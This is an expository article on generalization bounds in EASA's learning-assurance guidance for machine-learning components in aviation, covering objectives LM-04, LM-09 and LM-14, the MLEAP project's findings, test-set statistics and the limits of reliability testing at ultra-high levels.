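# Generalization bounds in learning assurance and their limits for billion-parameter models

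## What a generalization bound says and where learning assurance uses it

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and aviation equipment in the EU. Learning assurance is its proposed method for approving components that contain a trained machine-learning model. EASA asks companies seeking approval to include generalization bounds in their evidence. A generalization bound is a statistical upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on how badly a trained model performs on inputs not used in its training.

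Generalization bounds are of little use in approving conventional avionics software, because engineers write the program's rules themselves. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes how they trace every function to a documented requirement and show by test that the program satisfies it. A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image gives them much less to trace, because nobody wrote code that defines what a runway looks like. Instead, a training algorithm adjusted millions of numerical weights until the network's outputs matched the labels on a collection of example images. An engineer could inspect the training code and every weight and still not know whether the network will find a particular runway in low winter sun. The evidence has to come from data, namely the network's performance on some images and a reason to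 expect similar performance on others.

In 2021, EASA's draft of its first guidance identified the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on sampled data carries over to "unseen operational data", as Aviation Today reported. EASA (2024) published the second issue of that guidance, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024, and it is the latest final version. In it, EASA defines learning assurance as the "planned and systematic actions" that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, and that it generalizes and withstands adverse conditions well enough.

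None of this is binding law yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, had not yet responded to the public comments in September 2026. A third issue of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, came out in June 2026, and EASA (2026) still listed it as "Proposed" in September. Large language models are further from being covered. The 2024 guidance leaves their category to later issues, and AVweb mentions them as a research topic at EASA's September conference.

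### The W-shaped process and the three data sets

Aviation developers traditionally follow a V-shaped process. They refine requirements into design and code down one side, then test back up to the requirements on the other. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up that builds neural networks for pilot assistance, published a joint report that turned the V into a W by adding steps for machine learning. Developers collect and label data, plan the learning, train the model and verify it. Then they convert the trained model into something that runs on the target hardware, and verify that as well. The applicant proposes generalization bounds while planning the learning and checks them against test data after training.

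This process uses three data sets. Developers use the training set to fit the model's weights, the validation set to choose among designs (for instance, the number of layers or the learning rate), and the test set to assess the finished model. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two. The separation matters because a score is weaker evidence once someone has used it to make a choice. If a team trains forty networks and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score reflects luck as well as quality. Test scores can lose value in the same way. EASA warns that developers who rework the model after a disappointing test may have invalidated the test set and may need a new one.

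The operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions under which the component is meant to work, determines what the data should represent. For a runway detector, the ODD might cover altitude, time of day, weather, and the brightness and blur of the camera image, along with the dependencies among them. EASA's definition includes both the range of these parameters, which determines which images belong to the domain, and their distribution, which determines how often each kind of image occurs. Without the distribution, an average error rate has no definite value. For example, a detector that makes no mistakes in clear air and errs on one foggy image in five has an error rate of 0.2% if 1% of images are foggy, and 4% if 20% are.

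### Risk, gap and bound

A loss is a number that scores a model's output on one example, with lower being better. For the runway detector the simplest loss is 1 when it gets the runway wrong and 0 when it gets it right. Write $D$ for the distribution that produces the examples, $f$ for the model, and $\ell(f,z)$ for its loss on an example $z$. The true risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from $D$:

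$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\ell(f,z)]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is simply the error rate on new images. Nobody can observe it directly, because $D$ has no end of images. What developers can observe is the empirical risk, the average loss on a sample $S$ of $n$ examples:

$$\hat{R}_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f,z_i)$$

The generalization gap is the true risk minus the empirical risk on the training sample. EASA uses the absolute value of this difference, although for safety the gap matters only when the model does worse on new data than on the training data. An applicant needs both a low empirical risk and a limit on the gap, because neither is enough alone. A program that stored every training image with its label, and answered "no runway" to everything else, would have an empirical risk of zero but could have a very large gap, because it would miss every new runway. A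 detector that decided by coin toss whether a runway is in view would have a gap close to zero, but it would be wrong on about half the images, both training and new.

Bounding the gap requires an assumption about how the sample arose. The standard assumption is that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution $D$ and none carries information about another. Camera data easily violate independence. Neighboring frames look almost alike, so 50,000 frames from 40 landing approaches may contain little more independent information than 40 observations.

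Given i.i.d. sampling, a generalization bound takes this form, where $f_S$ is the model that training on $S$ produces:

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^n}\big[\,R(f_S) - \hat{R}_S(f_S) < \varepsilon\,\big] > 1 - \delta$$

Here ε is the tolerance on the gap and δ is the tolerated probability that the inequality fails. In an invented example, the sample has 50,000 images, ε is 1.2 percentage points and δ is 0.01. If a great many teams each drew their own 50,000 images from $D$ and trained a detector by the same procedure, more than 99 in 100 of them would get a detector whose error rate on fresh images exceeds its error rate on its own training images by less than 1.2 points. An applicant whose detector errs on 0.8% of the training images could then claim, with 99% confidence, a true risk below 2%.

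The 2% concerns images, while the 99% is a probability that EASA describes as "taken over possible data sets of a fixed size". The 99% is therefore not the chance that a given flight goes well, the share of flights on which the detector works, or the confidence one should have in a single detection. The applicant drew one data set and trained one detector on it. If that draw was unlucky, the claim is false on every flight, and more flying does not change that. An authority that accepted a hundred independent applications, each resting on a bound with δ = 0.05, should be prepared for an average of up to five false bounds among them.

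The 2% figure is an average over $D$, so a detector could meet it and still fail on every image taken into low sun, as long as such images make up less than 2% of the distribution.

EASA's guidance describes the true risk as the "expected operational error", which is correct only if operational data come from the same distribution $D$ as the sample. The document's glossary states this condition in its definition of "unseen data", the data on which a model should perform well, as coming from the same distribution as the training data. If operational data come from a different distribution, a situation called distribution shift, the bound still holds for $D$ but no longer covers the data the aircraft encounters.

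### Next-token prediction and bits per token

The same terms apply to language models, with a different loss. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Its basic training task is next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next. If the model gave that token probability $p$, the loss is $-\log_2 p$, measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 1/1,024 gives 10 bits. The average loss over a text is the model's bits per token. An average of 3 bits means that the model is roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely next tokens.

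GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that assigns each token the same probability, 1/50,257, has a loss of $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.62$ bits on every token. This is the natural baseline because a uniform guess requires no data. A model can do worse if it assigns a very low probability to the token that then appears. At a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 20 bits. Unlike an error rate, which cannot exceed 100%, the loss has no upper limit.

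A bound in bits per token has the same interpretation as the bound for the runway detector. Suppose someone proves with 95% confidence that a model's true risk is at most 7 bits per token. The 7 bits are an upper limit on the model's average loss on new text from the same distribution as the training text. The 95% is the probability, over random draws of the training text, that the bound holds. It does not mean that 95 out of 100 prompts get a good answer. Bits per token measure how well the model predicts existing text, so the bound does not establish whether the text the model generates is correct.

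### Three grades of bound

Bounds differ hugely in how much they are worth to an applicant, and it helps to sort them against a requirement. Suppose that the safety assessment for the runway detector allows a true risk of at most 0.1%. (All the figures here are invented.)

A first applicant takes a theorem that depends on the number of weights in the network, puts in the numbers, and gets a true risk of at most 340%. The theorem and the arithmetic are correct, but an error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound adds nothing to what we know without any data. Such a bound is called vacuous. By convention, a bound for a language model with GPT-2's vocabulary is vacuous if it is no lower than 15.62 bits per token, the score of a uniform guess. A model with a vacuous bound may still perform well. The applicant's detector might err on only 0.05% of images, but the method of proof was too weak to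 establish this.

A second applicant uses a better method and shows, at 99% confidence, a true risk of at most 23%. This bound is non-vacuous and proves that what the detector learned from its training images carries over to new ones, which is a real scientific result if the network is large. But the bound is far too weak for approval, because 23% is 230 times the risk that the requirement allows. The word "non-vacuous" in a paper's title means only that the bound shows some generalization, not that it is tight enough for approval.

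A third applicant shows that the true risk is at most 0.08%, again at 99% confidence. This bound is tight enough to meet the stated safety requirement. It can support an approval, provided that its loss counts the same failures as the requirement and that $D$ matches the operating conditions. This grade depends on the requirement, unlike the distinction between vacuous and non-vacuous. If the safety assessment later lowered the limit to 0.01%, the same bound would be only non-vacuous, even though the model, data and proof had not changed.

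For language models, it is not obvious where to set the threshold for the third grade. A requirement on a runway detector can limit the rate of missed runways, and the 0-or-1 loss counts those misses. Bits per token do not count any event that safety assessors would recognize, so somebody would first have to work out what a given number of bits implies for the failures that matter.

The question for a model with billions of parameters is therefore which methods, if any, can produce a bound of the third grade, and whether that bound uses the loss and distribution that matter for the operation EASA has to approve.

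## What EASA's objectives require

EASA writes its guidance as numbered objectives, each a sentence or two on what the applicant should do. Most come with an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's current view of how to meet the objective. Three objectives in the *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* concern generalization bounds and the test that follows them. Under LM-04, the applicant should "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". Under LM-09, the applicant should evaluate the trained model on the test set, and under LM-14, the applicant should verify the anticipated bounds on that same test set.

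### Before and after training

The applicant addresses LM-04 while preparing for training, when it also documents the model family, the learning algorithm, the loss function and its link to the performance metrics, and the performance it expects on each of the three data sets. A bound supplied at this stage is a forecast for this kind of model, trained in this way on this many examples. Some bounds are calculated from the trained weights, so the applicant can choose the method before training but can calculate the bound only afterwards.

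The runway detector with the invented figures shows how the three objectives connect:

| Objective | Stage | What the applicant supplies | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Before training | A bound on the generalization gap | With 99% confidence, a gap under 1.2 percentage points |
| LM-09 | After training | The error on the test set, passed on to the safety assessment | 90 errors in 10,000 images, or 0.9% |
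| LM-14 | After training | A comparison of forecast and measurement | Training error 0.8%, so a measured gap of 0.1 points |

The LM-09 result goes to the safety assessment, and EASA wants the applicant to relate it to the metrics used there and to explain any difference between those metrics and the ones behind the LM-04 bound. This can take a lot of work, because safety assessments in aviation usually limit failures per flight hour, while the detector's error rate is per image. A detector that processes ten images a second and errs on 0.1% of them makes about 36 errors an hour. If the errors are scattered, software that compares successive images can discard most of them. If they come in long runs, such as when the sun is low, the same software will let them through. The average error rate and any bound on it are the same in both cases. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks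 (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the integration of a network with filtering and tracking software as part of the safety assessment.

Converting the trained model for the aircraft's hardware can also change it slightly, for instance if engineers store its weights at lower precision to save memory. A bound on the original model does not automatically cover the converted one. In *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (December 2021), EASA therefore asks the applicant to rerun the test set on the converted model, explain any difference from the LM-09 result, and verify that the conversion has not damaged the properties established earlier. A separate verification step near the end of the process confirms that the model has reached the expected guarantees on generalization and robustness.

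EASA also does not currently accept any system that keeps learning in service. Such a system would soon differ from the model the applicant tested.

### Whether the test makes the bound redundant

Checking a generalization bound against the test result it was meant to predict is odd. The bound is a theorem, so if its assumptions hold, it needs no confirmation from another 10,000 images. A test set good enough to check the bound is also good enough to estimate the true risk directly. A held-out test bound uses only data that played no part in training or model selection, and the 90 errors in 10,000 images give one of roughly 1.1% at 99% confidence. Adding the LM-04 forecast to the training error gave 2%, so an applicant with both numbers would quote the held-out test bound.

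The LM-14 comparison can, however, expose a false assumption. Suppose the detector had erred on 3% of the test images. Chance variation over 10,000 independent images is a few tenths of a percentage point, so it could not explain an error one point above the 2% ceiling. The applicant might have drawn one of the unlucky training samples that δ allows for, or made a mistake in the calculation. More likely, the images were not independent, or the training and test images came from different distributions.

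Agreement between the bound and the test result proves much less, because the applicant with the vacuous bound of 340% passes LM-14 whatever the result. EASA prescribes no value for ε or δ under LM-04, and it generally leaves the acceptable levels of a model's metrics to the applicant and the use case. Someone still has to judge whether a bound that has passed the check is tight enough to be useful.

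The test set can also be too similar to the training set. Neighboring frames from one landing approach are different data points, so a team could split them between the two sets and still comply with the letter of EASA's rule against shared data points. The detector would in effect have already seen the test images, so the measured generalization gap would be tiny and LM-14 would appear to be satisfied.

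A bound that does not rely on the test set still has two uses. A team can use it to estimate, before collecting data, how many images the training will need. It can also remain valid after repeated use has spoiled the test set, because a bound based on the training data alone does not depend on how often the team has looked at the test score, as long as the team declared the range of candidate models in advance. But both uses require a reasonably tight bound, and EASA doubts that applicants can get one for a large network.

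### EASA's concession on large models

In its explanation of LM-04, EASA notes that more data typically tightens a bound and that a more complex model loosens it. It gives one formula based on the VC dimension, a measure of model complexity, and mentions that compressing a model can help. It acknowledges that for large models, such as neural networks, the values of such bounds are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It does not rule out that applicants may have sharper bounds in the foreseeable future.

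Until then, EASA points to bounds that the applicant can compute in the test phase and that do not depend on the model's complexity, citing 2018 work by Kenji Kawaguchi. These bounds require a large test set in addition to the training set. For a runway detector, that means more flights in more weather conditions and more hand-labeled images, none of which the team may use to improve the detector.

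Under this interim route, if the applicant uses the same test set to compute its LM-04 bound and to check it under LM-14, the check cannot fail, because the bound is the test error plus a margin. The applicant could keep the check informative by holding back a second test set, or by announcing, before running the detector on any test images, the size of the test and the largest number of errors it will accept. EASA does not address this problem in its explanation of LM-14. It asks the applicant to record evidence that the anticipated bounds are valid, and leaves the refinement to MLEAP, a research project that had not yet finished.

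The concession dates from 2020, when EASA and Daedalean finished the first of two joint projects called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). That project, which also produced the W-shaped process, examined what "generalization" could mean for a neural network in a safety-critical system, with a visual landing guidance system as its example. The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. Much of the project dealt with preserving performance guarantees in the move from the development computer to the aircraft.

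EASA drew on both projects for its December 2021 guidance. LM-04 in that guidance already contains the same concession and interim route, nearly word for word, and the check on the test set is called LM-13. In March 2024 EASA was therefore still relying on a four-year-old judgment about the state of the theory. That judgment concerned networks that detect runways and aircraft in images, which are far smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

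LM-04 requires an applicant with a deep network to provide a generalization bound, which EASA expects to be useless if it is computed from the training data. A useful bound would come from the test that LM-09 already requires. The simplest reading is that EASA wants a quantified claim and will accept it from any method that can deliver one. On that reading, LM-04 adds a statistical confidence statement to a test the applicant must run anyway, and the quality of the test set matters far more than learning theory.

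### Assurance levels, unlabeled data and bought models

EASA's 2021 guidance has a chapter on proportionality, which adapts the objectives to the application and scales them by risk. In 2024 EASA added that more critical applications call for stricter requirements on the independence of the test set. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA described the principle as matching the assurance effort to the safety risk and to how far people rely on the system. The paper gives the example of AI-based tools in approved organizations, which need formal qualification if their output goes unchecked into a safety-related activity but may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies that output.

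As a first step, EASA restricts unsupervised learning to components at a low assurance level. One of the main reasons it gives is that it expects LM-04 and LM-14 to be harder to satisfy for this type of learning, because bounds are difficult to obtain. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, so the developer can count the model's errors. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabeled data, for example by grouping similar flights. Often there is no right answer to count errors against, so it is unclear what the bound should limit.

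For aircraft equipment, the limit is level D, on a scale from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Equivalent limits apply to air traffic systems. To compensate for the missing labels, EASA suggests that the applicant could label the data afterwards, train a supervised model that mirrors the unsupervised one, and use the supervised model to support some of the objectives.

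Next-token prediction has features of both supervised and unsupervised learning. Nobody labels the text, but the next token serves as the right answer, so a developer can compute both an error and a generalization gap. EASA is cautious about unsupervised learning because such learning lacks an error measure. For language models, the main obstacle is instead that bits per token is a very different measure from the failures that a safety assessment counts.

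An applicant that buys a trained model has fewer ways to satisfy LM-04 than one that trains its own. EASA defines the generalization gap in terms of the error on the training set, and bounds based on training data also require the number of training examples and facts about the model family or the learning algorithm, all of which the supplier has. An applicant seeking credit for a bound that the supplier computed has to rely on the supplier's documentation for these inputs and for the assurance that the training examples were drawn independently from a known distribution. Even then, the bound covers the supplier's distribution, and the supplier of a general-purpose image model did not sample its images from one applicant's operational design domain.

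The test-phase route avoids most of these problems. The applicant can collect test data from its own ODD and measure the purchased model's error on them without knowing anything about the training algorithm. It still has to establish that none of the test data were in the training set. It can ensure this by recording the test set on its own aircraft after the purchase. If it uses public sources instead, it needs supplier records detailed enough to rule out an overlap.

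### What MLEAP tested

EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find workable methods for the objectives that its guidance had left open. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus, carried it out with LNE, the French national testing laboratory, and Numalis, a company that sells tools for verifying AI systems. The project's three tasks covered generalization, the quality of data sets and the robustness of models.

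The team selected 17 bounds from four families (EASA, 2024). Bounds based on uniform convergence depend on how rich the set of possible models is. Stability bounds depend on how much the trained model changes when one training example changes. Robustness bounds depend on how much the loss varies among similar inputs. Bounds in the fourth family use measurements of the optimization. The team examined the bounds first on paper for two standard network designs, then with trained models.

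Before training, the bounds were pessimistic, and they were vacuous for networks with far more weights than their task needs. After training they became tighter, but for deep networks they were still too high to offer useful assurance about the average loss. Some of the bounds were tight, but only for small networks with a lot of data. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues gave a more favorable assessment in *MLEAP Final Report*, finding that bounds for moderately sized networks can be precise enough to support confidence that the behavior seen on the test set will persist. They called the bounds computed for deep networks inconclusive.

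They also reported that some bounds based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalization, so the network with the worse bound tends to do better on new data. A team that used such a bound to choose between two designs would tend to choose the wrong one. This undermines the planning use of LM-04, whether or not the bound is tight.

The project's three aviation use cases show that many other problems can arise before a bound becomes relevant. One use case was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Its standard specifies the correct turn advice in lookup tables with about 600 million possible inputs, and engineers want networks that reproduce the tables in less memory. The team studied 45 networks, each with six hidden layers, which came close to the target of 100% accuracy but did not reach it. One answer, "clear of conflict", dominates the tables. The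 team tried two ways to correct this imbalance, but neither clearly improved generalization.

Of the three cases, ACAS Xu is closest to a small network with plenty of data, the setting where the bounds worked best. The bounds are also least necessary there, because the right answer for every table entry is known in advance. Engineers can in principle check the networks against the whole table, which leaves little to infer from a sample.

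The second use case was a system for detecting dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The target was 95% accuracy, but the fine-tuned network reached only 61.91% on dents and 41% on lightning strikes, mainly because the team had so few photographs. Even a perfect generalization bound would not have brought the network closer to approval, because it would only have proved that the network performs as badly on new photographs as on the old ones.

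The third was a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of at most 10% wrong words. Airbus supplied a model trained on its own recordings from a few French airports. The model performed excellently on those recordings and poorly on open data sets from other European airports. The team suspected overfitting, and listed the narrow range of airports, the audio quality and the model's older technology as possible causes. Even a correct and tight generalization bound computed from the Airbus recordings could have failed to predict the poor results, because recordings from other airports come from a different distribution. For comparison, the team took ready-made speech models trained on Czech-, German- and French-accented English from the public repository Hugging Face, and fine-tuned some of them further with the Airbus recordings. A company that buys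 its models would work in much the same way.

MLEAP's proposed process still has developers select and compute generalization bounds before designing the model, and revise them if the system's purpose later changes. But the project concluded that the bounds are not sufficient guarantees to rely on. Galibert and colleagues want applicants to supplement them with statistical hypothesis tests, simulations of different scenarios, and conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set that contains the right one with a chosen probability. They also recommend studying the errors, because an accuracy of 95% can be acceptable or dangerous depending on where the other 5% fall. They found that technical metrics often fail to reflect what the industrial system needs.

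EASA was more critical than the report. It said that the methods tried on simple practice tasks had not provided satisfactory generalization bounds and that others needed investigation. It called generalization "a key enabler for higher criticality levels" and said it would follow the research in the medium term. The demand therefore matters most for the most critical systems, for which EASA has no method to recommend beyond a large and carefully separated test set.

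### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

MLEAP's findings were supposed to reach applicants through a third issue of the guidance, binding rules, and an industry standard called ARP6983. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International, have been drafting the standard together, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. In July 2024 EASA scheduled the input to the standard for early 2025, the third issue for the end of 2025, and the rulemaking for completion by the end of 2027. The standard matters for LM-04 because EASA said in 2021 that it would complete its means of compliance partly as such standards progressed.

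EASA began the rulemaking in November 2025 with a proposal called NPA 2025-07. EASA presents it as detailed specifications that apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that teams with them (Level 2), according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply this general framework to the rules of each aviation domain.

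EASA (2026) took comments on the proposed third issue of its guidance until August 12. The draft adds Level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's announcement describes this wider scope but does not mention generalization bounds or large language models. It also does not indicate whether LM-04 stays, changes or is removed.

There is some evidence that EASA still makes the underlying demand, in looser words. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA lists questions that an aviation authority might ask an applicant, including how the applicant has verified that the model performs its function well enough and meets "generalisation and robustness properties". EASA also calls MLEAP's topics, which include generalization, central to making AI assurance practicable. Asking for a property is less demanding than asking for a quantified bound, since an applicant could argue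 that the model has the property from test results and error analysis, without computing an ε or a δ. But these are suggested questions for early discussions and do not revise the objective.

The clearest hint of how EASA might treat language models is in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation from the time of the November proposal. It gives LLMs as an example of hybrid AI, meaning techniques that mix machine learning with approaches based on logic or stored knowledge. This is surprising, because an LLM on its own is a neural network trained on data. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* reports that NPA 2025-07 excludes hybrid AI with a high safety impact, systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and systems that learn in service. That report is a summary on a website about drone regulation and has no official standing. If it is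 accurate and EASA applies Waller's classification, a language model with a high safety impact falls outside the proposed rules, however good a bound its developer can supply.

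## Bounds from a held-out test set

The held-out test bound, EASA's fallback for large networks, does not depend on a theory of how networks learn. The applicant runs a finished model $f$ on $n$ test examples and scores each with a loss between 0 and 1. The average loss is the test error, $\hat{R}$, and the applicant wants an upper limit on the true risk, $R$.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Because the model no longer changes and the examples are independent draws from $D$, the $n$ losses are independent random numbers with mean $R$. The test error comes out too low when the draw happens to contain too many easy examples. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often this happens:

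$$\Pr\big[\,R - \hat{R} \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The proof has three steps. For any positive number $s$, Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds $c$ with probability at most its mean divided by $c$) gives

$$\Pr\big[\,R - \hat{R} \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le e^{-sn\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\,s\sum_i (R-\ell_i)}\Big]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Independence then splits the expectation into a product of $n$ factors, and each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ because a loss cannot leave an interval of length 1. The right-hand side becomes $e^{-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8}$, which is smallest at $s = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

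$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, because the proof uses nothing about the model except that its losses lie between 0 and 1. A detector with a thousand weights and a language model with a trillion therefore get the same margin from the same number of test examples.

A margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence requires $n = \ln(100)/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 23,000 independent examples. A margin of a tenth of a point requires a hundred times as many, 2.3 million. If the loss ranges from 0 to $B$ instead of 0 to 1, the margin grows by a factor of $B$. Loss measured in bits per token has no upper limit, so a developer has to cap it before the inequality applies.

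### Counting errors exactly

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every loss between 0 and 1, including an error that occurs half the time, when chance variation is greatest. That makes it wasteful for rare errors. If the loss is 0 or 1, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution and no inequality is needed. Clopper and Pearson worked out the exact limit in 1934. After $k$ errors in $n$ trials, it is the error rate $p$ that solves

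$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \delta$$

The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest error rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one has a probability of at least δ. The earlier limit of roughly 1.1% for the runway detector is a Clopper–Pearson bound at 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 2.4% for the same test.

With no errors, the sum has only one term and the equation becomes $(1-p)^n = \delta$, so $p \approx \ln(1/\delta)/n$. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta) = \ln 20 \approx 3$, which gives the zero-failure rule that $n$ trials without a failure exclude a failure rate above about $3/n$. One failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

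By this rule, showing at 99% confidence that the detector meets the hypothetical requirement of at most 0.1% takes about 4,600 images without an error. But a detector with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the allowed rate, has only a 10% chance of making no errors on 4,600 images. To give it a 90% chance of passing, the team needs about 39,300 images and can then accept up to 25 errors. The team has to fix the number of images and the error limit in advance, because the stated confidence no longer holds if it keeps adding images until the result looks good.

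The rule also gives little assurance about long operation, because $3/n$ is defined as the failure rate at which $n$ trials would produce at least one failure with 95% probability. After $n$ trials without a failure, the bound therefore cannot rule out a 95% chance of failure in the next $n$.

### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say the most often quoted dependability requirement is that civil transport aircraft should have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. The requirement formally excluded software faults, which they considered unreasonable. The limit is less extreme than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft has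 many critical systems.

The zero-failure rule requires about three billion independent trials without a failure to show a failure rate of $10^{-9}$. If each trial is an hour of flight, one aircraft would need about 340,000 years of continuous flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about a thirtieth of the required hours before it retired.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their requirement was slightly different, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. With 10,000 copies of the system running in parallel, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years, and one failure is not enough for a statistically satisfactory result.

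Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to published data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving faults that are harder to find and whose repair improves reliability less. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. The approach is harder still for neural networks because retraining can change every weight, so failure-free trials of the old network do not count as trials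 of the new one.

Prior knowledge could in principle make up for limited testing. Littlewood and Strigini therefore also did a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability of surviving a further time $t$ after $t_0$ hours without failure is $t_0/(t+t_0)$. After $10^9$ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another $10^9$ is only 50%. An observer who wants a median time to failure of $10^6$ hours but will test for only $10^3$ must essentially believe the system meets that target before the test begins. A good development process does not justify such a belief either. If a method has succeeded on all of $n$ earlier projects, the same reasoning puts the probability of success on the next one at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 92% after ten projects.

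Nobody seems to have solved this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its most demanding safety level, but also recognizes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### What a component has to show

A learned component, however, rarely has to meet $10^{-9}$ by itself. Its error rate is one number in a safety assessment of the whole system, which has other sensors, monitors and usually a pilot. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an aircraft is allowed to follow a false runway position on at most one approach in $10^7$, and that a check against satellite navigation misses one false position in $10^4$. Then the detector can be wrong on up to one approach in 1,000. Establishing that at 95% confidence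 would take 3,000 error-free approaches, and doing the same for the check would take another 30,000 error-free trials, which is expensive but possible.

The multiplication is valid only if the check is no more likely to fail when the detector fails, and testing cannot readily establish this. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions of a program that vote on each output, each version failing once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the vote is wrong about three times in $10^{12}$ runs, or $10^{-8}$ per hour at one run a second. Without independence, the probability of failure per hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and coincident errors were far more common than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that one reason is that some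 inputs are harder than others for everyone. Two networks should likewise both make more errors on images of a runway in low sun, especially if they were trained on the same images. Satellite navigation is a better check because glare does not affect it.

Cima and colleagues are skeptical of leaving safety to a monitor. They discuss an experimental taxiing system in which a neural network follows the runway centerline, and a monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it straying or if a conventional vision program produces a different result from the network's. This can work on the ground, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and recognizing that a detector has missed another aircraft may be as hard as detecting that aircraft. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal the network's failures, without guaranteeing that the network works. They conclude that the learned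 component needs guarantees of its own and that engineers should keep it as small as possible. In their designs, it processes single images, and conventional software handles everything involving time.

This also affects the unit in which the requirement is stated. Butler and Finelli convert $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour mission into a failure probability of $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$ per input, for a system that processes ten inputs a second. Their conversion assumes that every input has the same chance of failure and that a single bad output brings the system down. Neither is true of a runway detector whose output passes through a filter that discards isolated errors. It is more useful to treat a whole approach as one trial, which fails if the filtered position would misguide the aircraft. The allowed failure probability per trial is then much higher, but a day of flying yields a few dozen trials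 instead of hundreds of thousands.

Testing also takes less time if the aircraft relies on the component less often. With the same $10^{-9}$ requirement and tests that take a tenth of a second each, the expected time to the first failure falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second to 32 years at one input an hour and 16 days at one a month. Butler and Finelli did not think this would help much, since slow systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to check every answer. It might still help with a planning tool that a crew consults once per flight, if a program can check the answers.

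### Choosing models by their test scores

The derivation assumed a fixed model, so it does not cover the best of $k$ models scored on the same test set, whose score partly reflects luck. The repair is simple. Each model has a probability of at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ of looking better than it is by ε or more, so the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most $k$ times as large. Solving for ε again gives a bound that holds for all $k$ models at once, including whichever one the team picks:

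$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln k + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The correction grows slowly with $k$ because it depends on the logarithm of $k$. With 10,000 test images at 99% confidence, the margin is 1.5 percentage points for one model, 2.0 for forty and 3.0 for a million.

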